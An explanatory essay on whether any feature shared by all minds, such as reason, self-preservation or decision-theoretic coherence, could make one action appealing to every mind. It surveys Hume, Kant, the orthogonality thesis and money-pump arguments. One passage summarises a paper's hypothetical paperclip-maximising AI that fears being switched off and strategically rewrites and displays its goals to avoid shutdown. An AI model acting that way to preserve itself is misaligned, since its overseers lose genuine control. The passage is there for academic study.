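# Could every possible mind find the same course of action appealing for its own sake?

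## What the question asks

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what could make them true. One of its older problems is whether some feature shared by all minds, or at least all agents, could make the same course of action attractive to each of them for its own sake. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, including rational choice, self-preservation, an aim inherent in action itself and the need to cooperate. If one of these had that effect, morality might be based on it and would then apply to any being, however strange.

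Two people who describe their desire in the same words may still want different outcomes, and so may not find the same course of action appealing. Suppose that Anna and Ben have escaped a shipwreck and have one life raft, which holds one person. Each wants above all to survive, and each would describe that desire as "that I survive". But Anna wants an outcome in which Anna lives, Ben wants one in which Ben lives, and only one of them can have it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gives a similar example in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Francis I of France assured the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever Charles wanted, when each wanted Milan for himself.

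If Anna and Ben instead each wanted as many castaways as possible to survive, they would have nothing to fight over, since both would think the result equally good whoever took the raft. Such an aim is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone who has it wants the same outcome. "That I survive" is agent-relative, because "I" refers to whoever has the aim.

Thomas Nagel stated the distinction formally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative* explains. On his account, every reason fits one pattern: for any person p and any event A, if A has the feature R, then p has some reason to promote A. The reason is agent-relative if the description of R mentions p, and agent-neutral if it does not. For the castaways, R could be "A helps p to survive", which is agent-relative, or "A helps someone to survive", which is agent-neutral. Either way, the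 principle begins "for any person p" and so applies to everybody, which is why people often confuse universal principles with agent-neutral ones. Egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only their own welfare, is universal. But it still gives each person a distinct aim, as David McNaughton and Piers Rawling explain in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011).

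### Minds, ends and reasons

A mind has, at least, mental states such as beliefs, sensations or desires, and philosophers disagree about what else it must have. An agent is a mind that acts for purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts with a broader definition, a being with the capacity to act, and allows that some beings may act without acting intentionally. The narrower sense fits this question better because the question is about what a being finds worth pursuing.

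Some possible minds may not be agents at all. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in a passage reproduced by the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires but no capacity for behaviour, so a Weather Watcher can hope for rain without being disposed to do anything about it. It is questionable whether such a hope is really a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, people with a desire tend to act, feel and think in certain ways, and the Weather Watchers would only feel and think in those ways. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, notes that by action Strawson meant overt public behaviour, so perhaps a Weather Watcher that directs its own train of thought is an agent. But if Strawson's case is possible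 as he describes it, a feature of all action is not thereby a feature of all minds.

Anna wants the raft because it will keep her alive. The raft is an instrumental end, something she wants because it helps bring about something else. Her survival may be a final end, something she wants for its own sake. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gives a way to tell the two apart in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He says that someone who wills an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it once they discover that it will not work. If Anna learns that the raft leaks, she stops wanting it. But if she wants to survive for its own sake, nothing she learns about what survival leads to would remove that desire.

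"Appealing for its own sake" describes how an agent wants something. This differs from intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". An agent could want something worthless for its own sake, or have no interest in something of great intrinsic value.

What moves an agent can also differ from what the agent has reason to do. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might instead introduce it because she thinks it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks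 company, and that thought would explain her action without justifying it.

Whether every mind would find a course of action appealing is a separate question from whether every mind has reason to take it. How closely the two are connected depends on what a reason is. On a desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to act because it helps explain how the action would get them something they desire. That there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because Ronnie wants to dance. If all reasons work like that, morality can give everyone reasons only if it serves some desire in each of them, and whether it does depends largely on what minds have in common. If reasons can hold regardless of desire, every agent might have reason to be moral even though some feel no pull towards it, in which case the answer to the question about appeal would be no.

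### Four tests for a shared feature

Any feature that someone proposes as the common ground has to face four questions:

1. Do all minds have it, or only all agents, all rational agents, or most of them?
2. Does it favour some actions over others?
3. Does it make the favoured action appealing as a final end?
4. Do all the agents that have it then want the same outcome?

One coherent description of a mind that lacks a given feature refutes the claim that every possible mind has it, but not the claim that most minds that actually arise have it. Agreement can also be accidental. Kant supposes that all finite rational beings took pleasure in the same objects and agreed on the means to them, and argues that this unanimity would still be "only contingent". Those beings would have happened to turn out that way, and beings of another kind could turn out differently.

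All agents may also share a feature that doesn't make any particular course of action appealing to them. Every agent has some aim, by definition, but it doesn't follow that all agents share an aim, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother. It is easy to confuse the two claims when the aim is described with a word as broad as "satisfaction" or "success".

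The action must appeal as a final end, so one that is merely useful to everybody does not qualify. Kant writes in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that a physician's rules for curing and a poisoner's rules for killing are of equal value in one respect, since each set achieves its purpose perfectly. He calls such rules hypothetical imperatives because they present an action as necessary for some further purpose. A categorical imperative would present the action as necessary in itself. Agents with many different purposes might all have a use for the same bottle of chemicals without any of them finding it appealing for its own sake.

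Happiness is a good test case because Kant thought it came as near as any desire could to being universal. He held that all rational beings with needs seek it by natural necessity, and people plainly want it for its own sake. But the desire for happiness hardly singles out any particular course of action. Riches may bring anxiety and envy, knowledge may only reveal evils that people hadn't noticed, and a long life may be a long misery. Kant says people would have to be omniscient to know what would really make them happy. Even when they settle on something definite, each person seeks their own happiness, which raises the same problem as the Milan example.

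Answering yes to questions 1 to 3 would be enough to answer yes to the literal question. If every possible mind wanted its own survival as a final end, all of them would find the same course of action, saving oneself, appealing for its own sake, even in the raft example. A shared morality usually also requires a yes to question 4.

Morality may not always need a shared aim. McNaughton and Rawling point out that common-sense morality is full of agent-relative requirements. Parents must care for their own children, and on the strictest views nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. Such a rule gives Anna the aim that Anna not kill, and Ben the aim that Ben not kill. These aims are distinct, but both can succeed, unlike the castaways' desires to survive. A morality could therefore consist of aims like these without giving everyone a single outcome to work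 for.

### Hume and Kant

Hume and Kant gave the two classical answers to whether reason could be the shared feature.

Hume argues that only something that represents the world can conflict with truth, and therefore with reason. Beliefs represent the world, but passions, his word for desires and emotions, do not. Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can be unreasonable only indirectly, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the agent chooses means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the judgement. So someone who prefers the end of the world to a scratch on the finger has made no mistake of reason. The argument does not favour selfishness, since someone who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness has made no such mistake either.

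Hume did not think people are like this. He counts benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature, and thinks people mistake these calm desires for reason because they produce little emotion. People share these desires because of human nature, and nothing in the argument requires other creatures to share them.

Hume's argument also does not show that the answer to the whole question is no. Even if reason does not condemn a preference, it does not follow that some mind could have that preference. That further claim is part of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final end. And because Hume's argument concerns only reason, some other feature might still make the same course of action appealing to every possible mind for its own sake.

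Kant argues that if "thou shalt not lie" is a moral law, it must hold for all rational beings, not only humans. Its basis must therefore be the concept of a rational being's will rather than human nature, and reason can examine that concept without help from experience. For Kant, the law covers every finite being with reason and will, and even God, although for God it is not a command, since a perfect will has no contrary inclinations to overcome.

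This is only a demand, and well into *Fundamental Principles* Kant admits that he has described what a categorical imperative would contain without yet proving that there is one. He and Hume agree more than their reputations suggest, because neither thinks that a desire everyone happened to have would be a law of reason. But Hume denies that reason alone can ever be a motive, while Kant holds that it can determine the will without any prior feeling of pleasure or pain. Constitutivists, who hold that some norms bind every agent because of what it is to act or to be an agent, have since tried to meet Kant's demand in other ways.

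Kant's candidate for an end that all rational beings must share is rational nature itself, and his argument for it faces the problem of the raft. Each person, he writes, necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does so too, on the same rational ground, so he concludes that the principle is objective and holds for all. But suppose Anna treats her own existence as an end and Ben treats his as one. That alone does not commit Anna to treating Ben's existence as an end. The argument depends on whether the ground is really the same for both and impersonal, and at this stage Kant calls the claim a postulate and defers its defence to a later section.

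### The range of answers

Many positions are possible between Hume's and Kant's, and some go further than either. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes six positions and says he is unsure which is right. The labels in brackets are Dai's own attempt to match them to academic terms.

1. There are facts about what one should prefer, and species that manage to build civilisations across galaxies tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings come to have similar preferences (realist and internalist).
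2. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings can discover them and feel their pull, but only with a part of the mind that lacks full control. Their eventual values are a compromise, partly shared and partly idiosyncratic (realist and externalist).
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent ones (relativist).
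4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection settles down, and the person can reasonably call the result their morality (subjectivist).
5. Reflection does not settle down even for one person. Where it ends may depend on the order in which arguments came up, or on a cup of coffee beforehand. There are still facts about rationality (moral anti-realist).
6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational. Perhaps no decision theory beats every other in every situation, and there is no agreed way to say which one wins overall (normative anti-realist).

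"Internalist" refers to motivational internalism, the view that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The most hopeful of the six positions still concerns only most intelligent beings, not every possible mind. Dai expects occasional paperclip maximisers, agents that want nothing except more paperclips, and supposes only that they stay marginal or that more sophisticated minds take them over. One reader replied that the stronger idea of a fact "inherently motivating to every possible mind" mistakes a fact's effect on people for a property of the fact. Another observed that intelligent beings might come to share preferences through evolution alone, in which case widespread agreement would be weak evidence that there was any fact to agree about.

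Dai's six positions concern what one should value and exclude cooperation and compromise, so the first does not cover a future in which most intelligent beings merge their preferences through a grand bargain. The castaways show why this exclusion makes sense. Anna and Ben could agree to draw lots for the raft, and both might sincerely want the draw to go ahead. Each would want it as the best available means to their own survival, and their final ends would be as opposed as before.

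In practice the line can be hard to see. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025), a later post that takes up Dai's distinction, describes two hypothetical AI systems that both decide against occupying many star systems. One decides this partly because of acausal trade, a sort of bargain between parties that cannot communicate and must each work out what the other would do, while the other has different reasons. An observer would see the same restraint in both. Hume's point about means suggests that the difference would show if the bargain stopped being worthwhile, because a system that had refrained only for the sake of the bargain would then lose interest in refraining.

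## The argument that no feature could do it

The negative answer is that, for any course of action, some possible mind does not find it appealing for its own sake. To prove this, its defenders need only show that two possible minds could have no final end in common, since no course of action would then appeal to both for its own sake. They do not have to show that every strange desire is possible.

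In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for a closely related claim, that for every argument, however convincing people find it, at least one possible mind does not accept it. The essay is about arguments rather than desires, but if its reasoning works for accepting an argument, it should also work for finding an action appealing. Yudkowsky supports the claim by counting possible minds and by describing how to build one that disagrees.

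### Counting possible minds

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so descriptions of a trillion bits or less could specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. A claim of the form "all minds have property X" has that many chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it, while "some mind has property X" has that many chances to be true.

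Suppose each mind had a 99.9999% chance of accepting an argument, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.999999 raised to the power of the number of minds. With ten million minds, that is already about 1 in 22,000.

But this calculation assumes that any given mind might be an exception, and that one mind's response is independent of another's. Neither assumption holds if the response follows from what it is to be a mind. There are infinitely many triangles, but that is no evidence that one of them has four sides. People who believe that every mind must accept some argument think minds are like triangles in this respect, so the number of possible minds gives them no reason to change their view.

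Such a limit might also be hard to spot. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares the counting argument to claiming that some integer has two different prime factorisations because "there are so many integers". No integer does, but that isn't obvious from the definition of an integer, and mathematicians had to prove it. Geraschenko suspects that similar theorems could rule out certain goals for very powerful minds.

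Geraschenko also points out that the counting argument supports too much. It works equally well for very powerful minds with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis had told Geraschenko that they exclude such minds. Yudkowsky conceded in reply that counting alone would prove "much too much", but thought it still useful against people who assume that any AI would want, say, to be left alone. Yudkowsky's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* calls the argument "exceptionally generic", because it applies just as well to any property of a mind.

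A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had raised a similar objection in 2013. The reader first argued that the premise undermines itself, because "generalisations about all minds are unlikely to be true" is itself a generalisation about all minds. Others answered that the premise is about generalisations, not minds. The reader accepted this and offered an analogy with prime numbers instead. Most prime numbers are odd, but it would be a mistake to conclude that 2 is odd because it is prime. Likewise, even if most properties do not hold of every mind, a particular one might.

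The answer this time was that the size of the space of minds gives a starting point. Someone with no special reason to think that an argument would convince every mind should expect that it wouldn't, just as someone who knows only that a number is prime should expect it to be odd. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, and the reader agreed that the burden lies with whoever claims to have found a universal argument. But once that person offers a reason, critics have to answer it, and the size of the space of minds doesn't help them do that.

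### Building a mind that disagrees

Yudkowsky's other argument, which does not depend on numbers, is that if one physical system responds to an argument by doing X, it should be possible to specify another that responds to the same argument by doing Y. Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind assents to a persuasive argument. An engineer could build a very similar system with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, indicating that the system does not assent. The grey man stands for any mechanism that would change the result.

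Yudkowsky argues against the idea that every mind has a core of reasonableness, a ghost in the machine, that could look over the mind's own programming and overrule it when given a good enough argument. A physical system has no such core unless something put it there. Whether an argument moves a mind depends on how that mind processes it, which is why Yudkowsky says that "compulsion is not a property of arguments." Stripping a mind of all its assumptions would leave something like a rock rather than a perfectly impartial philosopher.

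The construction certainly yields a physical system that outputs −3 volts, but it may not yield a mind that rejects the argument. If the rest of the system goes on reasoning and planning as though the argument were sound, it seems more natural to say that the mind accepts the argument and has a faulty transistor. Similarly, a calculator with a sabotaged display might show 5 for 2 + 2 even though it computed the sum correctly.

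The engineer could respond by changing more of the system, until it consistently reasons and acts as though the argument had failed. A critic may then deny that the system is still a mind, or that it is a rational one. The first denial is hard to believe if the system learns, plans and converses normally and rejects just one argument, since people do that too. The second is easier to defend, but it narrows the claim about every possible mind to a claim about rational ones. Kant would accept the narrower claim, since his own was about rational beings from the start. The critic still has to explain why rejecting the argument is irrational, without simply defining a rational mind as one that accepts it.

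### Persuasion and validity

Even if no argument persuades every mind, some arguments may be valid for every mind. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to science as much as to ethics. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the probability that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, update on the same draws by the laws of probability, and arrive at 2/7. Perhaps no argument could change its estimate, but the contents of the barrel would still not be a matter of opinion.

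The same goes for logic. A mind might accept "if A, then B" and accept A, but still refuse to conclude B. The inference is valid anyway, because validity depends on whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false, not on who is convinced. Yudkowsky concludes that validity, whatever it depends on, cannot depend on persuading all physically possible minds. He does not conclude that nothing is valid.

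The reader who gave the example of the primes thought Yudkowsky had missed the view Kantians actually hold. On the reader's interpretation, Kant believed that nobody with consistent beliefs could have reasons to reject the categorical imperative, not that everyone who heard the case for it would accept it. A machine that rejects every argument is therefore not a counterexample. One opponent replied that a mind could always stay consistent by starting out sure that the conclusion was false and giving up any belief that conflicted with this. The reader answered that a mind may be unable to give up some beliefs, because having them is part of being a mind. Much of the later dispute is about whether something similar is true of agents and their aims.

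If a course of action leaves even one mind unmoved, it does not appeal to every mind, whether or not that mind is making a mistake. But that mind could be making a mistake, so the grey man does not show that morality fails to apply to it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Someone who wants a thing for its own sake also tends to pursue it over time, so a desire is more than a voltage at one moment, and the negative answer needs whole agents with different final ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that such agents are possible and introduced the term "orthogonality thesis" for the view that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He finds it easy to imagine an AI that wants only to know how many grains of sand there are on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another that wants only to calculate digits of pi forever. If both agents are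 possible, then two possible minds have no final end in common.

By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts necessarily motivated anyone who fully understood them, a brilliant planner might lack the ability to understand them. His thesis therefore leaves open whether all fully rational agents have an end in common.

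Bostrom also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. A very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. Overriding desires would keep Bostrom's thesis true, because it is about what agents pursue. They would not support the negative answer here, because an agent can find one thing appealing for its own sake and still pursue another that it wants more.

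Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. An agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about logical possibility, so it does not imply that an agent with a chosen goal would be easy to build.

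### Constructing agents with arbitrary goals

Stuart Armstrong, who like Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, begins *General purpose intelligence* (2013) by admitting that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less efficient is one exception. Another is an agent whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to describe, since it could hardly function. He therefore defends a restricted version, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

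Armstrong describes how to make minds rather than counting them. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. The signal can be linked to any measurable goal, which AIXI will then pursue about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent with a goal G that tries to design a real-world machine to pursue G. The super-agent is also impossible, but if it could design such a machine, then the machine is possible.

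A sceptic can say that the super-agent would fail because a machine with goal G cannot exist. Armstrong replies that other claims would then have to be true as well. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive to build such a machine would also have to fail. No training process or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Even a wealthy society determined to achieve G itself could not do so. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims".

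People seem able to use their intelligence for almost any goal. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid. This is good evidence that skill at making paperclips doesn't depend on one's final ends, but weaker evidence that anything could have paperclips as a final end, because the people in the example want the money.

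AIXI raises a similar problem. A commenter on a 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* pointed out that AIXI can maximise only its reward or some other function of what it senses, not a state of the outside world. So an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips arguably wants the reward and makes paperclips as a means to it. One might say all such agents share a final end, though each would want its own reward, just as Anna and Ben each want their own survival.

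Another of Armstrong's constructions avoids this difficulty. Suppose someone builds an Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent agent with goal G could ask the Oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best achieves G. Together they would form a highly intelligent system that pursues G. A critic would have to argue that Oracles are impossible, that even the less intelligent agent could not have G as a goal, or that the combination is not really one agent.

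In the comments on the draft, Wei Dai suggested how the thesis might fail. An agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability might lead every agent to decide that the same goal is right. Dai noted that improving one's decision theory and choosing one's goals both involve questions about what one ought to do. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should determine an agent's goal if mathematical ability would not. Another commenter thought that an agent with a clear goal would have no reason to abandon it on finding it arbitrary, since abandoning the goal would not help achieve it. Dai doubted that humans have such clear goals, and wondered whether evolution almost always produces agents like humans.

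Dai's suggestion is hard to rule out, and moral realists have their own versions of it. But it applies only to agents above some threshold of ability. Agents below that threshold could still have different final ends, so even if the suggestion is true, it doesn't show that any course of action would appeal to every possible mind.

### Between independence and convergence

Some possible minds would not last long. One whose values changed at random every nanosecond would achieve nothing, and one that valued its own death above everything else would soon die. Excluding such minds narrows the range of goals, but it doesn't exclude a paperclip maximiser, which can have coherent preferences. Minds that would not last are also still possible minds, so the narrowing matters more for predicting which minds will exist.

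People can easily confuse the two issues. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who defend the claim that any goal is possible in theory, then write as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in practice. The first claim does not imply the second. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom would largely agree about evolved creatures. He expects intelligent aliens might well care about food, injury or their offspring, but thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

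*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that no argument persuades every mind. But it predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself, partly because an agent devoted to paperclips must keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. One reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Even if the prediction is right, the agents that lost would still have been possible minds.

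The AI researcher Jessica Taylor takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024): as agents become more intelligent their values tend to change, but they do not all end up with the same values. Taylor rejects the "diagonality thesis", on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which it is no harder for an intelligent agent to have a goal than it is to work out how to achieve that goal. Taylor takes the strong form to imply roughly that

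length of the agent's program ≈ length of the part for intelligence + length of the part for the goal + a constant.

Taylor expects some combinations of intelligence and goal to be shorter than this, because a goal can reuse concepts the agent already needs for thinking. If so, some combinations are more natural than others.

One of Taylor's arguments is that agents express their values in terms of what they think exists, and more intelligent agents revise their views of what exists. Someone might believe that surviving means keeping the same atoms, and then decide that replacing an atom with an identical one makes no difference. A defender of fixed ends can reply that this person wanted to survive all along and has only learned what survival involves.

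Taylor doubts that one can always separate beliefs from values in this way. Suppose one person thinks there is a one in three chance of rain, and minds getting wet ten times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Another puts the chance at one in two, and minds getting wet only five times as much. For both of them, the case for taking the umbrella outweighs the case against it by five to one. Both will take the umbrella, so an observer cannot tell from that choice alone which beliefs and values led to it.

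Taylor's model for how values might change is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its probability may settle almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but the algorithm adjusts it along the way to fit the probabilities of other statements. If values behave like this, more thinking will change them but need not lead every agent to the same ones. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from full convergence, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures. Very intelligent agents might therefore share some final ends, but Taylor's arguments do not identify one that every agent must have.

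An agent's surroundings may also affect which goals it can keep. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an artificial general intelligence that cares only about paperclips and worries that its programmers will turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give their desires as much weight as paperclips, and lets them see the change, because it expects to produce more paperclips that way. Since it now cares about the programmers, it doesn't want to turn everyone into paperclips even when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

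Changing its goals makes sense for an agent only if it expects to do better by the standard of its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and they can observe its goals at least in part. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change, and Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis fully applies to it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. If there were many evenly matched competitors, each would have to give up nearly all of its original goals to survive, and they might all end up with almost the same goals.

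These cases count against the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. But as Miller and colleagues note, each combination could still be possible in some environment, and the negative answer depends only on that weaker claim. The surviving competitors also would not necessarily want the same outcome. If each has come to want its own survival, they are in the same position as Anna and Ben with the raft.

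## Rational choice and whether it limits what one may want

Agents that choose badly tend to get less of what they want. Some possible minds may be hopeless at choosing, but perhaps every agent that does well for long has to choose rationally, and perhaps choosing rationally rules out some final ends and favours others. Decision theory gives the most exact account of rational choice. It mainly requires coherence, which means that an agent's preferences and beliefs have to fit together.

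### The money pump

Circular preferences are inconsistent. Suppose Clara prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and would pay a dollar to swap a drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea and ten dollars. She gives a trader the tea and a dollar for cocoa, then the cocoa and a dollar for coffee, and finally the coffee and a dollar for tea. Clara now has the tea she started with and only seven dollars. After two more rounds she will have one dollar left. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

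Clara can escape this version by looking ahead, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose she knows that there will be three offers, and that they will stop if she refuses one. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with tea and seven dollars, while refusing it would leave her with cocoa and nine. She prefers the cocoa, so she refuses the second offer, having paid a dollar for a drink she likes better.

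Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. Clara has tea, and the trader first offers to leave if she pays him a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her tea for coffee at no charge, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap it for cocoa. Clara works backwards. She would accept the cocoa, so if she refused the coffee, she would end up with cocoa. She prefers coffee to cocoa, so she would accept the coffee. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with coffee, and she would rather have tea and be a dollar poorer. So this time her foresight leads her to pay a dollar to keep her tea, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

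Gustafsson argues that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, and does not claim that people often meet such traders. The argument may be enough to show that circular preferences are irrational, but it is weaker evidence that successful agents won't have them, since an agent that never meets the trader loses nothing.

Clara can break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she comes to prefer tea to cocoa, tea becomes her favourite. Reversing one of the other two would put coffee or cocoa first instead. Coherence requires her to break the circle, but it doesn't determine which drink she should like best.

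### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (1944) worked out what coherence amounts to when outcomes are uncertain. They considered preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms, which in words are:

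1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
3. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
4. **Independence.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

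Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To calculate the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

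Utility in this sense measures preference and need not have anything to do with pleasure or welfare. Its scale is partly arbitrary, like that of a thermometer. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

Suppose a rescuer likes saving half of a group of castaways for certain exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of saving all and a 1/4 chance of saving none. If saving all has utility 1 and saving none has utility 0, then saving half has utility 0.75. Now imagine a wrecker who wants as many castaways as possible to drown, and whose utility for each outcome is 1 minus the rescuer's.

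| Outcome | Rescuer's utility | Wrecker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| All survive | 1 | 0 |
| Half survive | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| None survive | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between saving all and saving none has an expected utility of 0.5 for both the rescuer and the wrecker. The rescuer would rather save half for certain, and the wrecker would rather toss the coin. Because the wrecker's expected utility is always 1 minus the rescuer's, whenever the rescuer prefers one lottery to another, the wrecker has the opposite preference. Both maximise expected utility, so both satisfy all four axioms.

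Coherence restricts the pattern of an agent's preferences but leaves open what those preferences are for. Two agents with different ends might find it worthwhile to bargain, but neither would have to adopt the other's end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherence a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that coherence alone reveals little about what goals an advanced AI would have.

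### How much coherence rules out

Even the limits on pattern may be looser than they look. The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people seem to violate Independence. Most people would rather have $2,400 for certain than draw one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But many of the same people would rather draw from 100 tickets of which 33 pay $2,500 than from 100 of which 34 pay $2,400, when all the others pay nothing. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. Independence implies that those tickets should not affect which option one prefers.

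People who choose this way can explain that winning nothing is worse if they could have had $2,400 for certain. If that counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, their preferences may be coherent. Clara could similarly say that she doesn't mind paying to go round in a circle because she enjoys trading. Katja Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, gives the example of a traveller who seems to be an airline's money pump but doesn't mind.

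The AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that, if outcomes can include everything an agent does, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Even a robot that twitches at random then gets the highest possible score, though it doesn't seem to want anything. Shah concludes that maximising some utility function does not show that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but replies that a system worth modelling as a maximiser will probably seem goal-directed too.

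Gustafsson sees the danger that *Money-Pump Arguments* would prove nothing if agents could treat any two outcomes as different, so he proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, Clara cannot escape the argument by saying that tea she has paid to keep differs from tea she could not have kept for free, because Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about that difference. Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement, though a modest one, about what an agent may care about.

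Someone who thinks that rationality concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences can reject Gustafsson's rule and say that two outcomes count as different if the agent cares about the difference. If Clara cares only about drinks and money, her preferences are circular by her own standards, but they may not be if she also enjoys trading. This avoids having to judge ends as rational or irrational, but it also means that one can rule out hardly any behaviour as incoherent without knowing what the agent cares about.

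### Whether incoherent agents must lose

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences a utility function can represent, and their result does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

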